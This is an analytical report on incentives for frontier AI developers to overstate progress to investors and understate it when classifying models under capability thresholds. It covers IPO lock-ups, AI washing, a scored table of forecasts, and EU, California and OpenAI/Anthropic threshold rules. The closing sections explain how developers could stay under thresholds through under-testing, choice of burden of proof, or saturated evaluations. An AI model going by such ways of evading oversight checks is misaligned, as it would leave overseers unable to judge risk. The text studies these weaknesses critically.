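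Most insiders can't sell immediately. The financial data firm PitchBook, cited by The National, expects Anthropic to release locked-up shares in stages around its first earnings reports. Employees therefore gain most if optimism lasts until those dates. Those dates would also be good times to check whether employees' forecasts change once they have sold.

Computing contracts give a company another reason to keep expectations high. It has to reserve chips and data centres years before it knows what customers will pay for the models that run on them. Kahawatungu counts about $637 billion of contracts with named suppliers in Anthropic's prospectus, which is more than nine years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025. Its board could justify the increase only if it expected far more valuable models or far more customers. The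 company now needs rapid growth or new investors to pay for the contracts, and it will struggle to find investors if they start to think progress is slowing.

Some developers need money more urgently than others. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion in hand before its share sale and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's losses make it more dependent on its next funding round. In June 2026, OpenAI predicted recursive self-improvement by March 2028, while Anthropic called it plausible but uncertain. OpenAI's firmer prediction fits its greater need for money, but two companies are too few to show that this need caused the difference.

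Money raised on a forecast can help make the forecast come true. Investors who believe AGI is near pay for more chips, developers use the chips to train better models, and the better models attract more investors. An overstated forecast may therefore look accurate a few years later.

### Suppliers who gain from the same belief

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models, profits from this belief both by selling chips and by owning shares in the companies that buy them. Nvidia committed $30 billion to OpenAI's funding round early in 2026, according to Nairametrics, and has also invested in Anthropic and dozens of other AI companies. OpenAI's current and planned commitments to Nvidia amount to about 12 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Journal du Net. Anthropic expects to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

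Cloud companies have similar arrangements. Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI and sells computing power to Anthropic. Some of the money that suppliers invest returns to them as orders. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI and its rising sales both depend on the same expectation about AI, and both would fail if it proved wrong. An outsider might still count them as two separate pieces of evidence, the investment as an expert's endorsement and the sales as proof of demand.

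Nvidia doesn't need any particular developer to reach AGI, as long as several keep trying. The threat of regulation can discourage developers from saying that AGI is near, but it restrains Nvidia less, because laws on frontier models would require developers, not Nvidia, to test or report on them. The threat may still restrain Nvidia somewhat, because a government convinced that chips will decide which country leads in AI has a reason to restrict chip exports.

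### What bold claims do to share prices

*A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied companies that changed their names to Internet-related "dotcom" names during the dotcom boom. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares earned abnormal returns (returns beyond what would normally be expected) of about 74 per cent. Companies with little Internet business gained about as much as companies with a lot. The study found no sign that the gains later faded.

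Any company can change its name at little cost, so economic theory predicts that investors will ignore the change. Rau, in *Name Changes*, attributes the price rises that followed name changes to "hot markets", in which investors buy anything with even a vague connection to the fashionable industry. Lee (2001), in *What's in a name.com?*, also found that prices rose when companies added ".com" to their names, but they rose significantly more when other strategic investments accompanied the change, which suggests that investors were a little more discerning.

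Recent studies look for the same effect in AI washing, the practice of making false or misleading claims about AI to investors or customers. They typically compare how much a company talks about AI with how much it invests in it. *Speculation in the Age of AI*, a 2025 conference paper, found that investors overvalued companies for three quarters after inflated claims and corrected the error over the next seven. It also found that the correction was larger where professional investors held fewer of the shares and where outsiders knew less about the company.

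*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) found that, in mainland China's stock market, the companies whose talk most exceeded their investment earned positive abnormal returns for three to six months. Institutional investors with long horizons could identify these companies and sold some of their holdings in them, sometimes after inspecting their premises. Another paper on Chinese companies, *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), reports that some use cautious language in their annual reports and make their boldest claims in videos and on social media. It also reports that the number of listed companies mentioning AI in quarterly earnings communications rose by more than 380 per cent between late 2022 and mid-2025. Some of that increase must reflect companies that really did start using AI.

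A company can profit from exaggeration even if its shares are overvalued only briefly, because it keeps the money from any shares it sells before the price falls. In a sale as large as Anthropic's public offering, a price 10 per cent too high would bring in about $7.4 billion extra. But investors also reward accurate claims. According to the consultancy Keystone, a 2025 paper in the *International Review of Financial Analysis* found that when companies first made substantive disclosures about AI, their shares returned more than expected. So a rise in the share price after an announcement doesn't show that the announcement was exaggerated.

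None of these studies is about frontier developers, and there are good reasons not to apply the results to them directly. The companies in the AI-washing studies mostly claim to be using AI now, which researchers can check against spending or staff. Frontier developers spend so much on AI that they would look entirely sincere by that measure. Their overstatements are more likely to be about when transformative AI will arrive, which current spending can't confirm.

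Researchers also had little to measure until recently, because OpenAI has no public share price and Anthropic had none before November 2026. The companies' boldest statements often coincide with new models or revenue figures that would move a share price anyway. Researchers could now examine how Anthropic's shares respond to forecasts made on days without other news, but they would need many such days. A clear response would show only that forecasts affect the price, since a sincere forecast could raise it as much as a cynical one.

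### Warnings as marketing

A developer that promises medical breakthroughs has a commercial reason to say they are close. Critics suspect a similar motive when developers warn of disaster, since a company that calls its product dangerous is also telling investors that the product is powerful.

Events in June 2026 strengthened the suspicion. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted draft documents for a share sale. That same week it published its post on recursive self-improvement and proposed a global system for temporarily suspending frontier development. A week later, OpenAI, which was preparing its own listing, published its prediction for March 2028 and suggested an international body that could "slow frontier development if necessary". Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies also released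 their most powerful models yet within the same fortnight.

Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, said the talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*. He thought it was meant to address the public backlash against AI. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulation that would sideline its competitors. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments.

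The coincidence in June is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI was raising money in February, March and November of 2026 and preparing a listing in between, so almost any warning it gave would have fallen close to a fundraising effort. According to The Star, OpenAI has also been calling since 2023 for an international authority modelled on the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, with the power to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. A share sale three years later can't explain where that idea came from, but it might explain why OpenAI repeated it in June.

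If danger attracted investors, Anthropic should have emphasised it most when addressing them. If Mowshowitz is right that its prospectus played the danger down, that is hard to reconcile with this theory. It is compatible with Marcus's version, in which the warnings are aimed at a worried public.

Sacks's argument depends on which rules a company supports. Suppose a law cost every developer $20 million a year. Anthropic would pay 0.03 per cent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would pay a fifth of its revenue. Such a law would protect Anthropic from small competitors. But a law that applied only to the most capable models would burden Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and not the start-up. The warnings alone can't settle the accusation, but a company's lobbying on particular bills would be good evidence for or against it.

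A pause could also favour whoever is ahead when it begins, and in 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue. But an actual pause would halt the research that Anthropic says its business depends on. The company's proposal carried less risk because it would stop only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead, a condition The Star describes as "widely seen as nearly impossible to meet anytime soon".

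In September Amodei called on AI developers worldwide to slow the release of new capabilities, and later that month Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5.5. Critics can fairly call this inconsistent, though someone might do the same if they thought that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whatever its competitors do, but will slow down only with the rest of the industry. The commitment to admit evaluators is better evidence of sincerity than the call to slow down, because Anthropic will bear the inconvenience even if nobody copies it.

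Defenders of the developers reply that many people with similar financial interests say the opposite. Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, yet his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" promotes technology without any such alarm and treats regulation as an obstacle. LeCun spent more than a decade at Meta while dismissing fears of human extinction. If warnings were plainly the best way to sell AI, Meta and Andreessen should have used them too. This reply rules out a simple link between money and alarm, but alarm may still suit a company like Anthropic, which attracts customers and recruits partly through its reputation for caution.

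Scientists without a comparable stake share the concern. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, have warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity, and Hinton left Google in 2023 partly to speak freely about it. The companies therefore did not invent the danger to promote their products. But agreement that the danger is real is little evidence that transformative AI will arrive by a particular date, and developers seeking money have the most reason to exaggerate how soon it will arrive.

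Warnings also create problems for the developers that issue them. Sacks's accusation spread through the industry and the administration, which is awkward for a company that needs the government's goodwill. A plaintiff could also quote an old warning to prove that a developer knew about a danger. Issuing warnings anyway would be strong evidence of sincerity if these problems were serious enough to deter a company that didn't believe its own warnings, but they may not be. After months of such warnings, investors ordered about six times as many Anthropic shares as were available, according to The National.

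On this evidence, the marketing theory explains the timing and careful conditions of the 2026 proposals better than it explains why the companies issue warnings at all. But even sincere warnings can be inaccurate. Legislators are more likely to act on a danger two years away than on one twenty years away, so people who fear a catastrophe have a reason to shorten their estimates even if they own no shares. Officials are also more likely to consult a developer on how to govern AGI if they believe the developer is close to building it, and the developer may want that influence for commercial reasons, public-spirited ones or both.

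### Deep hype and present harms

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation in a vague and distant future. Because nobody can verify these promises now, they can attract money and attention for much longer than ordinary hype, which fades once customers try the product.

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that uncertainty sustains deep hype. People disagree about what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive, what it would be worth, and how it would affect the economy, international politics and human survival. Developers and investors fill these gaps with scenarios, metaphors and prototypes that make a machine nobody has built seem familiar. Because the promise is so broad, they can revise it after a disappointment. He contrasts this with the narrower promise of insulin, whose promoters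 would have found it much harder to recover from failure.

Venture capital suits promises of this kind. A fund that puts $10 million into each of twenty companies recovers all its money if one investment grows to $200 million, even if the other nineteen fail. So it can back a claim that is probably false if the reward would be large enough were the claim true. Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that funds gain moral standing by backing companies that claim to protect humanity's future, and that AGI's promoters use such claims to present private companies as the rightful stewards of technology and to dismiss democratic oversight as outdated.

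His paper is theoretical and rests on a selection of statements by prominent people in AI. It describes how belief in AGI could survive without proof, but it offers no way to distinguish exaggeration from a sincere and accurate forecast about something uncertain. Someone who correctly predicted the effects of electricity decades early would also have made a sweeping promise that nobody could verify at the time. Deep hype also fits some recent claims poorly. OpenAI's prediction for March 2028 has a date, and Anthropic's $17 billion of quarterly revenue came from customers paying for existing products. The concept better describes claims with no date or agreed test, such as the claim that AGI is coming into view.

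Other critics object that the warnings leave out present harms. According to The Star, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, argues that "the real danger is not in the future" but in present job losses, expanded surveillance and growing concentrations of power. A developer might well prefer a debate about hypothetical machines to one about its current products, because the current products can already expose it to lawsuits.

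Distant risks would crowd out present ones, however, only if the public had a fixed amount of attention to divide between them. Concern about one might just as easily increase concern about the other, especially as job losses and concentrated power feature in both debates. A better test would be whether bills on surveillance or employment stall when legislators turn to the loss of control over AI. Even if they did, a developer's warning could divert attention and still be accurate, so Whittaker's argument can't show whether the developer's dates are too early.

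## How developers' predictions have turned out

If developers overstate how close transformative AI is, the milestones they predict should tend to arrive late. Most of their AGI forecasts have not come due, but they have also predicted smaller steps, some only months ahead. Several of those deadlines have passed. A late milestone proves overstatement only if the forecaster's own evidence pointed to a later date.

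### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said in a public interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, which meant by September 2025 at the latest. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". He presented this second forecast only as a possibility, though people often remember it as a firm prediction.

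Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all professional programming, he was far off. In the first quarter of 2026, developers at more than 500 organisations told DX (2026), a company that measures programmers' productivity, that AI wrote about 30 per cent of the code they merged into shared codebases. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million code changes, and estimated that AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States.

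Amodei's forecast was closer if he meant Anthropic alone. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assessed it about seven months after he made it in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, drawing partly on conversations with Anthropic staff. Redwood estimated that AI wrote around 50 per cent of the company's merged code, and near 90 per cent on a minority of teams. It expected the company as a whole to reach 90 per cent nine to fifteen months after the forecast, two to three times as long as the midpoint of Amodei's range. Fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic reported more than 80 per cent. That figure is conservative because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's work, and the remainder includes code that no human wrote by hand either.

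Amodei's claim after the deadline is more troubling than the missed prediction. In an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, he said that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether AI really wrote 90 per cent of all the company's code, Amodei replied that this held on many teams but not uniformly. Journalists reported the first statement. The difficulty of forecasting can't excuse that statement, because it was about the present at his own company.

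A more innocent explanation is that Amodei was counting scripts and experimental code, as Anthropic's leaders do in their estimates. Redwood accepts that AI's share of all useful code was probably closer to 90 per cent than to 50 on this count, but doubts that listeners understood his prediction that way. Amodei should have said so if he meant the broader count from the start, and adopting it only after the deadline would have changed the terms of his prediction.

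Judgments of Amodei's forecast grew milder as AI coding tools improved. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had not written any code himself for over two months. The technology blogger John Gruber had saved the forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) he decided that Amodei was "only wrong insofar as his remarks were too facile".

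Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, still grades the forecast false "in the relevant sense", because the number of lines is the wrong measure. Redwood has a similar doubt, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Engineers whose AI tools write 90 per cent of their code might therefore be less than twice as productive as before. Amodei's forecast could have been exactly right and still been of little use for judging how close transformative AI was.

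### The automated research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was aiming for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that "we may totally fail at this goal" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, 2025). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements".

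OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it can get. An AI classifier judged whether the company's agents completed the tasks researchers gave them. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. This doesn't contradict the claim, since human interns need help too, but anyone who imagined a system that could work alone for days would say the goal hasn't been met.

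Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the assessment. A company can also meet its own goal more easily than it can forecast the wider world, because it can direct staff and computing power towards the goal. But a company interested only in hype would probably have left out the intervention rate. It might also have left out the warning that overall research probably won't speed up as much as the individual measures suggest.

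### Later than forecast, and earlier

The table gives further dated forecasts by developers and their staff. Most come from Taylor's collection, and the results are as of late November 2026.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis "next year for sure" | End of 2020 | Missed |
| Musk, 2024 | AI "smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
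| Musk, 2025 | Superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not yet met |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Models at Anthropic's third safety level: "We may actually hit that this year" | End of 2025 | Not confirmed, but safeguards applied as a precaution |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
| Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic, 2025 | AI able to "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | Met early on a benchmark |
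| OpenAI, 2025 | "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | Exceeded |

Musk has the worst record. Almost every year from 2015 to 2025 he said full self-driving was about a year away, whereas a forecaster who learned from mistakes would have started predicting longer delays. Tesla launched a robotaxi service in 2025. Eight months later, only four to eight of its cars were running without a person inside, and Tesla still followed them with chase cars, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, an anonymous and not very authoritative source. Musk's dates for superintelligence, which he defines as being smarter than any human at anything, have begun to slip as his self-driving dates did.

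In the interview where he made his forecast about code, Amodei also said that a model might reach Anthropic's third safety level. That level is for models that could, for example, let an unskilled person do weapons-related work that would otherwise require a doctorate in virology. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the level's safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. Amodei had said only that a model might reach the level, so his forecast was about right.

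Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 is much bolder. The company meant systems that match the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. It was more careful in its formal submission to the US government, which said such systems "could emerge" by then. Amodei was 70 or 80 per cent confident that something similar would arrive within two to four years. If he is well calibrated, forecasts like this one should fail 20 to 30 per cent of the time, so a single failure would prove little.

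Whether Schrittwieser's forecast came true depends on details Schrittwieser left out. The research organisation METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take skilled humans. According to Anthropic, by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of software tasks of 12 hours. Schrittwieser hadn't stated a success rate, so this result could count as meeting the forecast, but a grader who required autonomy in everyday research might mark it wrong based on OpenAI's intervention rate.

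OpenAI was too cautious about discoveries, expecting more significant ones only in 2028 and beyond. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #190*, it had released solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems by October 2026. A month later, his *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If the proof stands, a major discovery came more than a year earlier than OpenAI expected.

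Financial projections also proved too low. In early 2025 Anthropic reportedly expected revenue of $34.5 billion in 2027, but by the third quarter of 2026 its annualized revenue was already almost twice that. Developers have more reason to impress investors than any other audience, so this counts against the idea that they simply exaggerate. However, companies sometimes give investors low projections in order to beat them later.

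### Forecasters with less at stake

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters, people with exceptional records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Events they expected within six months typically took between six and eighteen. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI was a serious possibility by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype, so he had a reason to favor this conclusion, though he also reports that his own numerical forecasts were too slow.

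People who don't sell AI can also overestimate how fast it will progress. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development the scenario placed a year away would take about eighteen months.

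The group graded its own predictions, and the result depended on how it averaged them. The 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, but seven were about computing power, so the group averaged by category, which produced the lower figure. Some predictions were too high and others too low. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. On METR's measure, AI progressed slightly faster than the group's model implied, but at only 66 per cent of the pace shown in the group's published graph, which contained an error.

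Longer-range forecasts by outsiders can't be scored yet. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert substantially underestimates the pace of AI progress.

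In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, predicted much earlier dates: August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI. A weakly general system has to pass a set of tests that includes a school mathematics exam and an old video game. A general one also has to assemble a model car. This difference in the rules accounts for four years, which is more than the gap between many optimists and sceptics.

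Todd's conclusion may also depend on what one measures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. So AI may have beaten most people's expectations on benchmarks but fallen behind the boldest ones in ordinary work. Developers who quote benchmarks accurately can still give the impression that progress is faster than their own staff experience.

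### What else can make a record look bad

People remember bold failures better than modest successes. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest predictions, and only one of the five settled by August 2026 had come true. The four misses included Amodei's forecast about code and Musk's about superhuman AI. By contrast, State of AI Report's *Predictions* covers every forecast one annual publication made, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The publication graded itself, so leniency may explain part of the difference, but a list of loud predictions would look bad even if graded fairly.

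Graders also disagree. The Ledger counts Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. *AI 2027* similarly predicted that AI would "function more like employees" that year, and the AI Futures Project graded that prediction as fairly accurate.

A second distortion arises if optimists are more likely to join AI companies, as Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested. Suppose researchers' honest estimates for AGI are spread evenly from 2028 to 2046, with an average of 2037. If the third with the earliest dates join frontier developers, the average inside those companies is 2031. That average will be six years too early if AGI arrives in 2037, even though nobody exaggerated, and correct if it arrives in 2031.

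Frontier AI developers also tend to be led by people whose optimism about AI has proved right at least once. Amodei traces Anthropic's founding to a bet, made around 2019, that models would keep improving as developers trained them with more computing power and data. People who bet against this did not end up running frontier developers. The leaders' success could reflect insight or luck, but either way it has given them little reason to become more cautious.

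Private evidence, by contrast, should make insiders most accurate about their own companies over the next few months. Amodei's forecast about code is therefore harder to excuse if he meant Anthropic than if he meant the whole industry, about which he knew less. Private evidence is also a reason not to treat insiders' disagreement with the average expert as a sign of dishonesty. By Todd's scoring, the insiders were right to expect faster progress than the experts did.

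A single miss is weak evidence of bias. Redwood interprets Amodei as giving his forecast about a 65 per cent chance of coming true within six months. The Redwood writer who assessed the forecast had expected it to fail, and estimates that he would have outscored Amodei by slightly over one bit, meaning that he gave the actual outcome a little more than twice the probability that Amodei did. Someone who had trusted both equally should now favour him over Amodei by about two to one. It would take several such misses to show that a forecaster is badly biased.

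### Does a near date show sincerity?

A dishonest forecaster would be safer with a distant or vague date. Amodei chose one that anybody could check within six months, which suggests that he believed it. But this argument works only if a miss is costly. Suppose a bold forecast brings a developer an extra $2 billion from investors, and being punished by them for a miss would cost it $5 billion. If punishment is certain, a developer that knows its forecast is false loses $3 billion by making it. If the chance of punishment is only one in five, the expected cost falls to $1 billion and the developer gains by lying.

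Investors show little sign of punishing developers for missed predictions. Eight months after Amodei's deadline passed, Anthropic's valuation stood at $965 billion. But its sales were also growing extraordinarily fast, so investors had good reason to forgive a forecast that was wrong about timing but right about direction. They might have been less forgiving if progress had stalled. Musk has kept predicting near dates after a decade of misses, so he presumably doesn't think the misses do him much harm.

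Loose wording also makes a near-term forecast less risky. Amodei never defined "the code", so he could say his forecast had come true when outsiders thought it had failed. A near date is therefore better evidence of sincerity when the forecaster defines the measure in advance and lets someone else apply it. Redwood wants Anthropic to publish its figure and method in a document such as a system card, where the company takes more care to avoid false statements. It also praises Amodei for making checkable forecasts at all, since executives who expect only ridicule for a miss may stop making specific forecasts.

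### Optimism with and without a motive

Company leaders have tended to expect new capabilities too soon, by a factor of up to about three, but it is much less clear that their financial interests are the cause. *AI 2027* was too early by a factor of about one and a half, which is within the leaders' range, and its authors do not sell AI models. Taylor's collection includes even larger errors by people who don't run AI companies, among them an online commentator who thought that one AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of development. One would expect this pattern if optimists choose to work on AI or talk about it. Financial interests could still have a modest effect that these figures don't show, since nobody has scored leaders and unpaid optimists on the same set of questions.

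Developers underestimated both their revenue and the discoveries their models would make. If incentives were the main cause of their errors, they should have overestimated both. The influence of incentives is easier to see in how developers judge their own predictions afterwards. Sincere optimism can explain why Amodei expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code by September 2025, but it explains less well why he called the prediction "absolutely true" when, on the usual measure, AI was writing about half of Anthropic's code. He had better data than his listeners and chose the more flattering description, at least until Benioff pressed him.

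Todd's range can be used to roughly correct short-range forecasts. OpenAI's goal is to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which Altman announced 29 months ahead. Applying the range to that goal would give a date anywhere from March 2028 to the start of 2033. But Todd tested the range on only 18 months of progress, and nobody knows whether it holds for longer forecasts.

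## Why developers understate: thresholds that trigger duties

Developers benefit from optimism when they sell shares, but when they classify their own models, they often have a reason to understate what those models can do. Several laws and company policies impose extra duties once a model reaches a set level of ability or training compute, called a capability threshold. A developer whose model is just past the threshold has to do much more than one whose model is just short of it, even if the two models are almost identical.

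### A cost that arrives all at once

Suppose a policy requires a developer to spend $500 million on security once AI doubles the speed of its research, and each extra 0.1 of speed-up is worth $100 million to the company. A developer that goes from a speed-up of 1.99 to 2.01 gains $20 million but has to spend $500 million. The extra speed makes up for the cost only at about 2.5, so every developer between 2 and 2.5 would be better off at 1.99.

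Economists call such a jump a notch, and businesses respond to notches. French labour law, for example, imposes many additional duties on firms once they have 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found an unusually large number of firms just below that size. A firm can stay below the threshold by hiring fewer people or by reporting fewer than it has. Similarly, an AI developer can hold a model back to stay under a threshold, or report that the model is under it when its own evidence suggests otherwise. Only the second is understatement, and the first may be what policymakers wanted.

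### Thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test these models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

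Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or it becomes known that it will. In its notification, the provider can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel.

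A common approximation for training compute is six times the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens needs 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. One trillion more tokens would raise that to 1.02 × 10^25. Providers also have to count the compute used for fine-tuning and synthetic data, and the Commission's guidelines allow estimates that a provider judges accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider could therefore honestly report a model near the threshold as either above or below it.

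California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and other material changes. Developers have the most duties if they also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two figures after amendments in 2026, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

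Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue in a single quarter, far too much to fall below the revenue threshold. The largest developers have more room for judgement in the thresholds they write for themselves. These have legal weight under SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

### Thresholds that companies set themselves

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. A model is Critical if it could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has separate thresholds for weapons and for automated research. The most relevant threshold here is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", in the July 2026 wording that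 Cotra (2026) sets out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

| Level | What a model or company must reach |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks given only a goal |
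| OpenAI, High, self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, Critical, self-improvement | Automates AI research fully, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Helps people make known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Overall progress runs, or Anthropic expects it to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research |

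Anyone with the training records can check a compute figure against 10^26, but to apply most of the levels in the table, someone has to decide what counts as "many" systems, a "strong" engineer or a "plausible" cause.

### When the measurement straddles the line

Suppose a developer measures how much AI has sped up its progress and gets a range of 1.7 to 2.3 times. Its best estimate is 2, which is also the threshold.

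If the developer waits for proof, it will declare the threshold crossed only when the whole range lies above 2, which for a range this wide means a best estimate of 2.3. If it has to act unless it can rule out a crossing, it should have acted when the best estimate was 1.7. If it follows the best estimate, small choices can decide whether the threshold counts as crossed, since leaving out one benchmark could lower the estimate from 2.02 to 1.98.

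If growth is 0.1 a month, the duties start six months later under the rule that requires proof of a doubling than under the rule that requires the developer to rule one out. During those months, the developer can truthfully say either that it hasn't established a doubling or that it can't rule one out, but these statements would leave most readers with very different impressions.

The two rules also give the developer different incentives to test. Suppose it tests less and its range widens to half a point on either side of the best estimate. If its duties begin only once a crossing is proven, it can now wait until its best estimate reaches 2.5, so poor measurement delays its duties. If it has to rule out a crossing, its duties begin at 1.5, and it has good reason to pay for better tests.

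Industries facing regulation have often tried to put the burden of proof on those who support it. Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" from the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies promoted doubts about the science and called for more evidence before anyone acted. They compare a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco with a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing an earlier Californian AI bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is striking, but people who find the evidence thin ask for more in the same words as people who are stalling. A developer's willingness to collect the missing evidence is a better guide to its motives.

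### What counts as ruling out a level

Testers can find only the abilities they look for. A model might fail a task when given an hour and basic tools, but complete it when given a day and software built for the task. A developer that finds no dangerous ability has learned little if it didn't test thoroughly, but more thorough testing can only move the model's results closer to a threshold that triggers burdensome duties.

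A test also can't show that a model remains below a capability threshold once the model answers nearly every question correctly. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, records that the model had reached the top of many of Anthropic's concrete tests, so the company's conclusion that catastrophic risk was low rested partly on judgement calls. Charnock and colleagues note that the harder tests of AI research ability are difficult to run reliably and may also be approaching their ceiling.

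When tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, developers rely on opinion. For some earlier models, Anthropic asked its own staff whether Claude could replace a junior researcher. These employees know the work better than anyone outside the company, but a yes would have imposed duties on their employer. Outsiders often can't reproduce such judgements because some of the evidence is private. For example, when METR assessed Anthropic's February 2026 conclusions about automated research, the evidence included non-public results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration.

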